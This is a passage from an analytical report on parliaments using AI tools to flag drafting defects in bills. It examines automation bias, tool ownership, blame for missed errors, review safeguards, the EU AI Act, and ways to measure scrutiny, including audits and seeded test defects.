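A parliament might instead cut the committee's budget. Neither outcome appears to have been documented, but governments do promote AI tools for the staff time they save. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a UK tool that sorted more than 50,000 consultation responses into themes in about two hours. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government estimated that using the tool more widely could save 75,000 days of work a year. Officials deciding a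 committee's budget could see the hours a tool saved, but not the defects a smaller staff would miss.

Technical flags could also crowd out more important concerns. If an adviser turned every accepted flag into a question for the minister, the minister would receive a serious question about search powers among many about wording. Ministers often answer the Australian committee late already, and the extra questions might delay the important reply until after the vote. This is conjecture, and a committee could avoid much of the problem by settling small errors privately, as the lawyers for the UK's Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments do.

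The burden of checking AI-written material is better documented. Stanciuc reports that European Parliament officials are worried about a sharp rise in amendments written with AI, some of which cite laws that do not exist. The OECD's *AI-Generated Legislative Drafts Overwhelm US Congressional Lawyers* (2026) reports that lawyers spend more time correcting AI-written drafts than they would spend writing from scratch. Checking other people's AI output might therefore use up the time that a committee's own tool saves.

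### When drafters and reviewers use the same model

Drafters can run a checking tool before a committee sees the bill. Suppose they use the tool from the example and correct all 12 defects it flags. The committee then receives a bill with 8 defects, none of which the tool can detect.

If the committee reads this bill unaided and finds half of the remaining defects, 4 will survive. If it reruns the tool the drafters used and its readers find only 10% of what is left, about 7 will survive. Both results are better than the 10 that would survive if nobody used the tool. But once the drafters have used it, running it again only adds false alarms and unwarranted reassurance.

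Drafters and reviewers can already use the same products. Estonian officials ran Ilves's public tool on their own bills, and a parliamentary adviser can use it too. The OECD report lists ChatGPT and Claude among the tools that congressional staff and outside groups use to draft legislation. The European Parliament lets its members and staff use both chatbots for less sensitive work.

No study appears to have measured shared blind spots in bills, but there is evidence from other tasks. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, running one model three times found no extra errors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two programs from the same developer that detect AI-written text. The first missed 36% of the texts that the second missed, but only 4% of those the second identified. The two programs may share training data or a detection strategy. The first still identified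 64% of the texts the second missed, so a related tool can add something.

A committee may not know which tool the drafters used. The IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of officials from 23 parliaments, reports that much of parliaments' AI use is informal and undeclared. It gives a preliminary figure of 88% for the share of parliaments now using AI in some way.

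### Flags as political ammunition

Opponents of a bill could publish a tool's flags as proof of bad drafting. In the example, an opposition member could announce that AI had found 40 problems, although 28 of the flags were false alarms. The government might then dismiss the whole list, including the 12 real defects. Readers on the government's side would accept fewer true flags, so *k* would fall.

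Political use could also improve scrutiny. An opposition member has a strong reason to investigate a flag that a busy adviser might set aside, and to keep raising it until the minister replies. The effect probably depends on whether members check the flags before they publish them.

Nobody appears to have documented either effect with a bill checker, but people use AI to oppose government decisions. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that an AI tool already exists for objecting to planning applications in the UK. AI can also help parliaments manage large numbers of proposals. The Italian Senate has described using it to group similar amendments and identify possible attempts to obstruct a bill.

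Flagging could do the most harm in committees that depend on agreement between parties, such as the Scottish Parliament's Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee. Members may find it harder to agree on technical flags if they start to treat them as attacks on the government.

### Who runs the tool?

Whoever runs a checker decides what it looks for, how readily it flags a clause, and who sees the results first. In *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process*, De Vrieze raises the concern that governments often adopt AI earlier than parliaments, which strengthens the executive's existing dominance. De Vrieze works on accountability at the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British organisation that supports parliaments abroad.

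A government-run checker could correct errors before a bill reaches parliament. Ilves told modparl that he expects executive officials to build more sophisticated tools that include the official drafting guidance. These might be excellent at finding drafting errors, but ministers would have little reason to want a tool that flagged problems with their own powers. This is a guess about their motives, and a justice ministry might still want such warnings about another department's bill.

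Estonia already has a dispute over government control of parliamentary software. A bill would write Sätla, a new digital platform for law-making, into law, and parliament might eventually process bills on it. In *Arvamus Riigi Teataja seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnõu (879 SE) kohta* (Riigikogu Kantselei, 2026), the parliament's administrative office, the Riigikogu Chancellery, supported a technical system that would reduce routine work and improve the quality of legislation. But it objected that the government would set the platform's rules, including the types of legal act and the stages of procedure, which it considered a problem for the separation of powers.

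The Chancellery asked to keep control of the database that parliament's work depends on, while making it compatible with the government's system. Sätla is a platform for preparing and processing bills, not an AI checker. But the same argument for keeping control would apply to a checker built into it, because the government could then decide which defects parliament's own software checked for.

Parliaments can also run their own tools. According to Stokel-Walker, the Italian Chamber of Deputies has backed the GENAI4LEX-B project, which summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. The IPU reports that the Estonian parliament has an internal tool that uses OpenAI models to consult its database of bills and the official gazette.

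A parliament that runs a tool still depends on the tool's supplier. One parliament at the IPU meeting reported that a provider had switched off its model two weeks earlier, so staff had to find and test a replacement at short notice. A replacement may miss different defects, and advisers who have learned the old model's weaknesses would have to learn the new one's.

Ilves likes the idea of civil society owning a checker that journalists and citizens could use to warn of defects in bills. The government could not stop such a tool from flagging an overly broad power. But outsiders can check only published drafts, and somebody has to maintain the tool. Ilves told modparl that he was looking for civic organisations to take on his tool in a neutral, nonpartisan way.

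### Who takes the blame?

After the gambling tax error, the Riigikogu Chancellery dismissed Piia Schults, a parliamentary adviser with 32 years' service. Its director, Antero Habicht, told the public broadcaster that the error had triggered the disciplinary proceedings but was not the only reason for the dismissal. SBC News reported that he also cited circumstances that emerged during the proceedings.

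One of these was a newspaper interview in which Schults had said that a law needs time to mature and that a wrong word can do great damage. The Chancellery accused her of negligence and of harming parliament's reputation by speaking to the press. In *Official dismissed over faulty gambling tax legislation to contest the decision*, she accepts that the mistake was "terrible" but says she understood reputational damage to be the main argument against her. She planned to challenge the dismissal in court.

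Others disagreed about how much Schults was to blame. In ERR's *Expert*, the governance expert Külli Taro argued that a committee's adviser must make sure the text is correct, and that Schults had more than a week to check it after the second reading. But Taro also noted that the error had come from the finance ministry's proposals, and said the committee's members were responsible for reviewing the bill and the Chancellery for the process. The parliament's president had recommended against dismissing Schults. According to SBC News' *Estonia adviser who was axed after Gambling Tax Act misstep to appeal*, the finance minister said the dismissal did not seem fair, while the Chancellery called it "unavoidable and necessary".

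The case did not involve an AI checker, so it is evidence about blame rather than flagging. It shows that an adviser can lose her job after an error that ministry officials and members of parliament also failed to stop. If she had dismissed a flag, her position would have been worse. Ilves joked that a committee chair who ignored a warning would have no excuse, and the same could apply to an adviser.

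Flagging could change how advisers divide their time. If an adviser wrongly dismisses a flag, there is a record of the warning, but if they miss an unflagged defect, they can point out that the software missed it too. An adviser who fears being fired therefore has good reason to document an answer to every flag, even if they would find more serious defects by reading the rest of the bill. Advisers would accept more true flags, which raises *k*, but they would have less time for unflagged clauses, which lowers *u*. They might also pass doubtful flags to the committee to be safe.

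These effects are conjecture, and accountability could also make people more careful. Advisers would have different incentives if a committee held them responsible for the whole bill than if it only asked whether they had answered the flags.

Fear of blame may also hide a tool's weaknesses. The public broadcaster pointed out that Schults's dismissal could make other officials less willing to speak openly. If advisers are afraid to admit overlooking an unflagged defect, their colleagues can't learn which defects the tool tends to miss.

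### How will junior staff learn?

Officials at the IPU meeting worried that AI is taking over tasks through which junior staff have traditionally learned about parliament and its procedures, over years of hands-on practice. But the meeting's summary contains no evidence that anyone's skills have declined.

The most valuable practice for a scrutiny committee's advisers may be reading an unmarked bill and deciding what to query. A junior adviser who always starts with AI flags would learn to judge them but might get little experience of searching for defects. The medical studies of skill loss offer limited reassurance, because they mostly followed doctors who already knew how to work without AI, while a new adviser might never have learned.

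A gradual decline in advisers' skill could make the tool look better than it is. Suppose experienced advisers find 10 of the 20 defects unaided, but their successors, who trained with the tool, find only 6 unaided and 11.6 with it. Testing only the successors would suggest that the tool nearly doubles the catch rate, although their predecessors found 10 without it.

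## How can the review be arranged so that people still read what is not flagged?

The simplest safeguard is for an adviser to read the whole bill and write down every concern before seeing any flags. Nobody appears to have tested this or any other safeguard in a parliament. The evidence comes from hospitals, a court, online experiments and flight simulators, and it is stronger on how people handle wrong advice than on how they search unmarked text.

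### Reading before the flags arrive

If reviewers read the whole bill before they see the AI's flags, the flags can't narrow their search. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists likewise read each scan before they saw the AI's results. The order may matter less for a single question. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped doctors whether they saw its answer before or after forming their own. But those doctors had one case to think about, while an adviser with a long bill also has to decide where to look.

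In the invented bill from the previous section, the tool flags 12 of the 20 defects and raises 28 false alarms. The 8 unflagged defects are worth five points each and the 12 flagged ones are worth one point each. Suppose the bill has 100 clauses, and an adviser needs six minutes for each clause and ten minutes to check each flag.

| Arrangement | Defects found, out of 20 | Weighted score, out of 52 | Reading and checking time |
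|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, no tool | 10.0 | 26.0 | 10 hours |
| One reader, flags first | 11.6 | 14.8 | 7 hours, plus skimming |
| One reader, whole bill first, then flags | 15.4 | 31.4 | 17 hours |
| Two readers, only one of whom sees the flags | 15.8 | 33.4 | 17 hours, plus skimming |
| Two readers, no tool | 15.0 | 39.0 | 20 hours |

Changing the order so that the single reader does not start from the flags more than doubles that reader's weighted score. It also adds about ten hours, so the review takes seven hours longer than it would without the tool.

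The main weakness is that an adviser who knows the tool will run later may read less carefully the first time. The figures hold only if this doesn't happen. Reading first also gives only partial protection against commission errors. The doctors in the skin condition study answered alone first and still abandoned some right answers.

### A second reader who never sees the flags

With two advisers, one can work from the flags while the other reads the bill without seeing them. The flags then don't influence where the second adviser looks throughout the review, and the two can work at the same time. Skitka's experiment with pairs did not test this arrangement, because both people could see the aid's messages.

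The table suggests that a second person adds little once the first has read the bill unaided. Two careful readers without a tool get the highest weighted score, which counts against flagging, but they need about three more hours of work. These figures overstate what a second reader adds because they treat the two readers' mistakes as independent. Advisers who trained in the same office probably overlook some of the same defects.

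The arrangement fails if the readers talk too early, or if a busy office comes to treat the reading without flags as a formality and drops it. The Swedish MASAI trial cut second readings of mammograms by using a risk score to choose which scans got one, but no bill checker has a score supported by comparable evidence.

### Making the reader commit to a view

A reader can go through every clause without considering any of them. Cognitive forcing functions make people think before they accept a computer's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such functions with 199 people. One made participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request.

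Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But people tended to dislike the designs that worked best. People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more than others, so a committee can't assume that every adviser would gain equally. The AI offered an answer to every question, so the experiment tested commission errors and didn't measure whether people searched harder for problems the AI had missed.

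For a bill, the software could hide the flags until the adviser has marked every clause "concern" or "no concern" and given a short reason. At one minute per clause, this would take 100 minutes of the ten-hour reading. The obvious way to get around it is to paste "no concern" into 60 boxes without reading the clauses.

A committee's form should also record an unfinished clause as unread by default. The website in the default judgment experiment by Worledge and colleagues did the opposite, marking as satisfied any requirement that a student had not finished within ten minutes.

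### Quotations instead of explanations

Making flags faster to check can leave advisers more time to read unflagged clauses. The court assistant's quotations were meant to make checking faster. For each question, the assistant retrieved either four or ten pages that seemed relevant. A language model copied out the passages it needed, and an ordinary program searched for each passage in the original file and discarded any it couldn't find. The model then wrote a recommendation using the remaining passages.

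Students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement and 12.8 seconds faster. This cut their time by about a quarter, or roughly a minute and a half per case of seven requirements. Accuracy did not improve for every kind of defect. Students caught 12 of 19 defects in debtors' addresses with the assistant and 13 without it, and they caught three of the six defects in the record of who had owned the debt both with and without it.

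Matching quotations to the original prevents the model from inventing a source, but it can't show that the passage is relevant or that no other passage changes its meaning. The case files averaged about 55 pages and the model received only the retrieved pages, so anything decisive elsewhere never reached it, although the researchers found this rare in the cases they used for development. An adviser checking a conflict between the kennels bill and the animal welfare Act should therefore open the current version of the Act and read the text around the quoted section.

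A missing provision has no text to quote. The flag could instead quote the clause that lets the council revoke a licence, then list the sections the software searched for a right of appeal. The adviser could check that list in a few minutes.

Explanations without this kind of evidence are less useful and can do harm. Worledge and colleagues cite three studies in which explanations, including ones a model wrote in its own words, increased people's reliance on wrong recommendations. People can easily mistake a plausible argument for proof. Worledge and colleagues also cite research showing that the reasons a language model gives don't necessarily match how it reached its answer.

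Explanations seem to work when they help people check the answer themselves. For example, an adviser can check "Section 4 sets fees, and section 5 deals with licences" when both sections are displayed. But "This power may be disproportionate in view of its broad scope" mostly repeats the conclusion, so the adviser still has to do the whole assessment.

### Showing what the tool did not examine

An adviser may assume that an unflagged clause is sound when the software never had the law needed to check it. A coverage statement, which lists what the tool did not check, can prevent this mistake. For example, it might record that the tool had no access to the Act cited in clause 14, or that it never searched for missing rights of appeal.

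No study appears to have tested such a statement, but related experiments suggest that a vague one would have little effect. In Kunar and Watson's study, only the more forceful warning reduced over-reliance. The students in Dixon's study adjusted well to an aid that often missed failures, but they saw every mistake it made, which advisers rarely would.

The software can produce most of the statement, so preparing it takes a few minutes per bill. The statement becomes useless if the same paragraph appears on every report. Attaching the information to individual clauses, in the order of the bill, would make it harder to skip and give the adviser a list of places that need an ordinary check.

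### A threshold for each kind of defect

A developer who sets one threshold for every flag treats a wrong cross-reference and an unjustified power alike. A committee can do better by deciding how much staff time it is willing to spend to find one defect of each kind. For each kind, the lowest acceptable share of correct flags is the time needed to check one flag divided by the time the committee is willing to spend to find one defect. The figures below are invented.

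| Kind of defect | Time to check one flag | Time worth spending to find one defect | Lowest acceptable share of correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cross-reference | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 20% |
| Contradiction with another Act | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 25% |
| Over-wide power | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 7% |

With these values, the tool should show flags about powers even when they are quite doubtful, but hold back doubtful flags about contradictions. The models that checked privacy policies would fail the test for contradictions, because only 15% of those they reported were real.

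Error rates differ by type of defect, even after people have checked the AI's work. When students using the court assistant objected to a case over the last payment date or the legal time limit, 57% of their objections were right. When they objected over who had owned the debt, 21% were right, though the sample contained only six such defects.

Setting thresholds requires a record of past flags that experts have judged. Experts would need about 33 hours to judge 200 flags at ten minutes each, and staff would need to repeat some of this work whenever the supplier changed the model. Members may also disagree about how much it matters to catch an unjustified power. A low threshold adds checking time and can also make people slower to act on correct warnings, as happened with Dixon's students when their aid raised many false alarms.

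### Accountability and training

An adviser who is accountable only for the flagged clauses has little reason to read the rest of the bill. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports making one adviser responsible for the whole bill and asking them about unflagged clauses too.

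The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant difference when they told pilots that they would have to account for their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Holding advisers accountable takes almost no staff time, but it can fail by making them defensive, particularly if they expect punishment for honest mistakes. It is also of little use unless the committee can find out what they missed, which it might do through seeded defects or audits.

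Training can show reviewers examples of defects that the AI missed. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who experienced its failures during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but this did not always stop them from following a wrong one. Training in AI also did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from faulty advice.

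A parliament could train advisers for half a day on old bills, first showing them the tool's flags and then the defects it missed. The examples should include missing rights of appeal and overly broad powers as well as mistakes that anyone would spot. The training's effect may fade once the tool has performed well for a few months, so it would need repeating with recent bills. It could also teach advisers to look only for the kinds of defects they were shown.

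### What ordinary review adds

Chohlas-Wood's simulation of benefit payments estimates how much it helps to search cases with no flags. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions fell below the error threshold under different assumptions, first with AI flags alone and then with ordinary reviews of unflagged cases added.

| Assumption | Flags alone | Flags plus ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
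| Main version | 19 | 26 |
| The AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 |
| The AI flags 60% of detectable errors, instead of 80% | 17 | 25 |
| Staff correct 60% of the real errors flagged, instead of 80% | 17 | 24 |
| Staff also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases | – | 27 |

Ordinary review limits the harm from overestimating the tool. If the AI recognises fewer kinds of error than expected, relying on flags alone succeeds in five fewer jurisdictions, while combining flags with ordinary review succeeds in only one fewer. A committee faces a similar risk because it doesn't know its tool's catch rate.

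The last two rows show a different problem. In the main version, a case got no further review if staff failed to correct a flagged error, whereas a case the AI had missed completely could still get an ordinary review. Searching the unflagged parts of flagged cases brought every jurisdiction below the threshold, though usually at a higher cost.

A flag on a clause should never count as a review of that clause. If the tool flags a wrong cross-reference in a clause that also lets inspectors enter homes, an adviser might correct the number and move on without reading the power of entry.

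In the main version of the simulation, staff checked all the flags first. This isn't evidence against the advice to read before seeing the flags, because Chohlas-Wood gave each ordinary check a 50% chance of success, whatever the reviewer had already seen. The simulation therefore leaves out automation bias and can't show whether starting with the flags makes the later search worse. It does support doing ordinary reviews, and the other safeguards are meant to keep those reviews as effective as the simulation assumes.

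### What the guidelines and the law require

In its December 2024 guidelines for AI in parliaments, the IPU recommends that parliaments start with small pilot projects and keep robust human oversight. In the guideline on risks, it adds that experts must validate AI output, that the whole system must be auditable, and that parliaments should set rules for disclosing AI use in legislative processes. In the guideline on oversight, it calls for regular reports and for a named position or body with the authority to withdraw a system that doesn't meet parliament's standards.

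These recommendations would support most of the safeguards above, but they don't require anyone to read unflagged text. Under the IPU's strictest day-to-day model, "human-in-the-loop", a person mediates every decision the AI makes. A committee could meet that standard by ruling on all 40 flags, even if nobody had opened the other clauses. The officials at the IPU's meeting in May 2026 came closer to the problem when they discussed AI agents. The IPU reports that they concluded that before a parliament starts using an agent, it must settle who will supervise the agent, how, and at what points in the work.

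Few parliaments have their own binding rules on AI. Bar-Siman-Tov cites a 2024 survey in which 7% had comprehensive legislation and internal regulations on AI, and 14% had internal procedures.

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires the supplier of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of this tendency, understand the system's limitations, and disregard or override its output. These requirements apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

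Article 14 probably doesn't apply to a tool that checks bills. The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe that list as exhaustive. One of its eight areas is "administration of justice and democratic processes", but the entries under it concern courts, dispute resolution, elections and referendums. The examples in the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* do not include a parliament checking a bill.

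Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without Rights?*, argue that this is a gap because tools for drafting laws or finding inconsistencies in them can affect democratic decision-making and fundamental rights. The Commission can add new uses only within the eight existing areas, and Rangone and Megale doubt that law-making fits the Act's idea of a democratic process. They prefer European guidelines and voluntary codes of conduct, and suggest the IPU could draw up a code for parliaments. National rules or self-regulation are also possible, but would vary between countries.

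Closing the gap might achieve little by itself, because Article 14 requires awareness, and reminders to verify did little in Skitka's experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a similar criticism, that the law's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The Act's strictest rule on oversight, for remote biometric identification, generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This guards against false matches but doesn't require anyone to look for people the system failed to identify.

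One of the Commission's examples is closer to good practice for committees. In it, software compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft doesn't address. The Commission would exempt this software from the high-risk rules because it only improves work a person has already completed, provided it doesn't influence how the judge answers those questions. An adviser who opens the flags after reading the whole bill would be using a checker in much the same way.

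### One bill in one week

The timetable below applies these safeguards to an invented committee with six members, a secretary and two advisers, A and B. A 100-clause bill arrives on Monday morning, and the committee must report on Friday. The tool produces 40 flags.

| When | Who | What they read | Sees the flags? | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 to 10 | Secretary | Checks that the tool received the right version and all 100 clauses, runs it, and lists any laws it lacked | Yes | 1 |
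| Monday, 10, to Tuesday noon | Adviser A | The whole bill and the explanatory memorandum, with a note on every clause | No | 10 |
| Monday, 10 to 6 | Adviser B | All 40 flags, each against the quoted text and the current law | Yes | 7 |
| Tuesday morning | Adviser B | Every new power, offence and official decision, to see whether the bill provides limits and appeals | Yes | 3 |
| Tuesday afternoon | Both advisers | Each other's notes, followed by any clause on which they disagree | Yes, A for the first time | 4 |
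| Wednesday morning | Both advisers | The disputed clauses again, while drafting comments | Yes | 8 |
| Wednesday afternoon | Six members | Five unflagged clauses each, on a clean copy | No | 0 |
| Thursday | Members and all three staff | Members' own concerns first, then the draft report | Yes | 3 |
| Friday morning | Secretary and Adviser A | Any text that has changed, and every citation in the report | Yes | 4 |

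Adviser A starts at clause 51 and then returns to clause 1, so the later clauses don't always get a tired reader. On Tuesday afternoon, after seeing the flags, A can add concerns but can't delete an earlier concern without giving a reason. A also chooses the 30 clauses for the members to read, from those that affect rights or give ministers powers. The reading takes each member about an hour, and the members receive the draft report only after they have sent in their comments.

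The week takes 40 staff hours. The tool accounts for about 13 of them: one to run it, seven to check its flags, four to compare notes and one to run it again on Friday. Most committees could not do this for every bill. The Australian Scrutiny of Bills secretariat examined 207 bills for 18 reports in 2023–24, about 11.5 per report. If every bill were this long, each report would take about 460 staff hours, but ten full-time staff work only about 375 hours a week.

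Many bills are much shorter, and a single adviser can handle them by reading the text before opening the flags. When a long bill leaves too little time for the full timetable, the committee should drop the flags about minor drafting errors before it shortens Adviser A's reading. If the House wants to pass a 100-clause bill the same day, an adviser with three hours can read about 30 clauses properly, and the report should list the rest as unread.

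## How could a parliament tell whether its scrutiny is improving?

A parliament can find out whether AI flagging helps by giving advisers test copies of bills with known defects and comparing what they catch with and without the tool. It can also audit clauses the tool did not flag. The figures that are easiest to collect don't measure whether flagging helps.

### Figures that can rise as scrutiny gets worse

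Software can easily count the flags it raised, the flags advisers accepted and the hours advisers took. In the invented bill with 20 defects, an adviser who starts from the list of flags accepts about 11 of them and saves up to three hours. Those figures would look good in an annual report, even though the adviser misses most of the serious defects.

A supplier can also produce more flags by lowering the tool's threshold, and advisers who check less carefully will accept more flags and finish sooner.

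The number of instruments a committee reports is also a poor measure of its scrutiny. According to the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Work of the Committee in Session 2019–21* (2021), the committee considered 1,227 instruments and drew 85 to the House's special attention. It reported 77 of these because of their policy interest, so a higher total might only mean that ministers had made more important regulations. Percentages can also mislead when they are based on few instruments. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments reported 100% of the Food Standards Agency's instruments in 2024–26, but the agency had made only one.

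### Concerns that no flag suggested

A more useful measure is the share of a committee's concerns that the AI did not flag. If advisers still search the whole bill, they will probably keep raising some concerns of their own.

A committee can get a baseline by running the tool on bills it reviewed without it, then calculating the share of its original concerns that the tool fails to flag. In the invented bill, the unaided committee finds 10 defects and the tool misses 4 of them, so the baseline is 40%. When the committee works from the flags, it finds 11.6 defects on average, of which 0.8 are unflagged, so the share drops to 7%. That drop should prompt the committee to check whether advisers are still reading the unflagged clauses.

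The measure takes almost no extra work, because advisers only have to record where each concern came from. But they could improve the figure by adding trivial concerns or claiming a flagged problem as their own discovery. An independent lawyer should therefore check a sample of the concerns, and advisers should write down their own before they look at the AI's flags.

### Auditing unflagged clauses

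The US food benefits programme that Chohlas-Wood simulated already has a thorough audit of this kind. Each month, states randomly sample households that receive benefits. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information, so they can find errors that don't show up in the original file.

A parliament could ask an experienced lawyer to do the same with a random sample of unflagged clauses. The lawyer should have the relevant Acts and the explanatory memorandum, but not the committee's report.

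Suppose the lawyer reads 150 unflagged clauses and correctly finds no defects. Some of the unflagged clauses the lawyer didn't read may still be defective. If the true share of unflagged clauses with defects is *p*, the chance of drawing 150 sound clauses in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is 1.98%, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the share is about 2%. Dividing 3 by the number of clauses read gives almost the same answer.

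Even with a limit of 2%, up to 100 clauses could be defective if the parliament has 5,000 unflagged clauses in a year. If the lawyer catches only half of the defects, the limit doubles to about 4%. The calculation also treats the clauses as independent, so 150 clauses from three bills by the same drafters would provide less evidence than 150 clauses from 100 bills.

At half an hour per clause, the audit would take 75 hours. The lawyer could still overlook missing provisions when reading single clauses, so they should also sample official decisions and check whether each bill provides limits and a right of appeal.

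### Laws that correct earlier laws

Some defects come to light when a government passes a law to correct them. From 19 December 2020 to 27 April 2021, 33 of the 326 instruments that reached the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee corrected earlier ones. That was 10.1%, about double the rate the committee considers tolerable. Departments were then writing many regulations on the pandemic and Brexit, often to very tight deadlines.

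This measure reflects real defects, but it reacts slowly. A correcting instrument fixes a fault in an earlier text, so this year's figure partly depends on the scrutiny of previous years. Even a modest fall, from 10% to 8%, would also take many instruments to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a parliament would need about 3,200 instruments before the change and 3,200 after it. Each period would be as long as two and a half sessions like 2019–21, and many other things could change in that time.

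Governments also correct only the errors they notice and want to fix. A minister has good reason to repair a wrong cross-reference but may be happy to keep an overly broad power.

A simple count of correcting instruments would also give one that fixes a section number the same weight as one that fixes an error that cost people money. The UK Parliament's *Lords Committee raises concern about lack of data on landlords* (2023) describes regulations that corrected the rules on who pays to repair certain historical defects in buildings. The original rules did not properly count the wealth of a landlord's parent and sister companies, so some landlords passed costs on to leaseholders. The committee was concerned that there were no data on how many had done so.

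### Fake threats at the airport

Airports have long used seeding. With threat image projection, software occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener checking the bag presses a button if they suspect a threat, and the software immediately shows whether it inserted one. The airport also records every inserted threat that the screener misses.

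The system is partly meant to keep screeners alert, because people overlook things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, but 30% when they appeared in 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes another study in which researchers tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and making them respond more slowly. The only one that worked was adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

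Seeding has improved vigilance in some laboratory tests. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for the letters T and O among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding searches with known targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. But in another, where every seeded target was the same letter, students got no better at finding the other letter. A parliament that seeded only wrong cross-references might likewise make advisers better at finding those but not other defects.

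A second reader may be just as good a use of the time. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) used volunteers and simulated scans to compare two people reading every image with one person reading each image alongside many extra images that contained a known target. The extra images increased both correct detections and false alarms, and Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people distinguished targets better. The experiments were small and did not involve radiologists.

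Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, though the airports may have differed in other ways. Serious defects in bills are probably much more common than bombs in luggage, so seeding may improve advisers' vigilance less. A parliament has a stronger reason to use seeding, which is to measure how well its advisers find defects.

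Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million inserted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Screeners who found more of the inserted images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items, 79% on average, than of the inserted images, so their scores on the images overstated how well they detected real items.

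A screener's score needed about 100 inserted threats to be reliable enough for a first indication, and an average of 214 to reach the level recommended when the result affects someone's job. An adviser who reviewed test bills with ten seeded defects each would need more than 20 bills to reach that level. A parliament should therefore use seeded defects to compare ways of working rather than to rank its advisers.

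Poor fakes can also distort the scores. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that about one in six images looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the neatly arranged items around it. Poor alignment made threats easier to spot, though the overall effect was small. Without it, screeners would have missed an estimated 12.8% of threats instead of 11.7%.

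Unusual wording or numbering could reveal that a defect was seeded. An experienced drafter should write the defects, and another lawyer should try to pick them out from genuine clauses before anyone uses them. The drafter would also have to replace the defects regularly. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with repeated images.

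### Seeding copies, never the live text

An inserted threat appears only in the on-screen image of a bag. When a screener spots it, the software removes it and the screener examines the image again. But members vote on a bill's text, so a seeded defect could become law if nobody noticed it. One extra word in Estonia's gambling tax bill was enough to exempt online casinos.

Even if an official planned to remove the defect before the vote, the text would already have spread. Members might draft amendments to a false clause, and companies might start preparing to comply with it. People would also have good reason to distrust any bill parliament published afterwards.

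A parliament should plant defects only in copies of old or withdrawn bills, mark every page as a test, and store the copies separately from its working documents. One official should keep the list of planted defects. Advisers will know they are being tested and may read more carefully than usual. The difference between their catch rates with and without AI flags is therefore more informative than either rate alone, although the extra care could also hide some of the automation bias that occurs in ordinary work.

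### How many seeded defects are enough?

Suppose advisers catch 50% of seeded defects unaided, and a parliament wants to know whether a tool raises this to 65%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of defects needed in each arm (the aided and unaided halves of the test) is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.575 × 0.425) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35)]² ÷ 0.15²

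Here 0.575 is the average of the two catch rates and 0.15 is the difference between them. The calculation gives about 170 defects in each arm. Detecting a smaller improvement requires more defects per arm, about 390 for a rise to 60% and nearly 1,600 for a rise to 55%.

These figures hold only if catching one defect is unrelated to catching another. In practice, an adviser who is tired or unfamiliar with the subject may miss several defects in the same bill. Researchers measure the similarity of results within a bill on a scale from 0, for no connection, to 1, where an adviser catches all the defects or none. They multiply the number of defects by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of defects per bill and *r* is the similarity. The table uses an assumed similarity of 0.1.

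| Seeded defects per bill | Defects needed in each arm | Bills needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 170 |
| 5 | 238 | 48 |
| 10 | 323 | 33 |
| 20 | 493 | 25 |

Putting more defects in each bill saves reading time, but a bill full of mistakes would make advisers unusually suspicious.

### A trial that several parliaments could run

Few parliaments could run a large enough trial alone, and real defects are also scarce in any one parliament. The Scottish Parliament records that its committee reported only one instrument for apparently defective drafting in one quarter of 2025.

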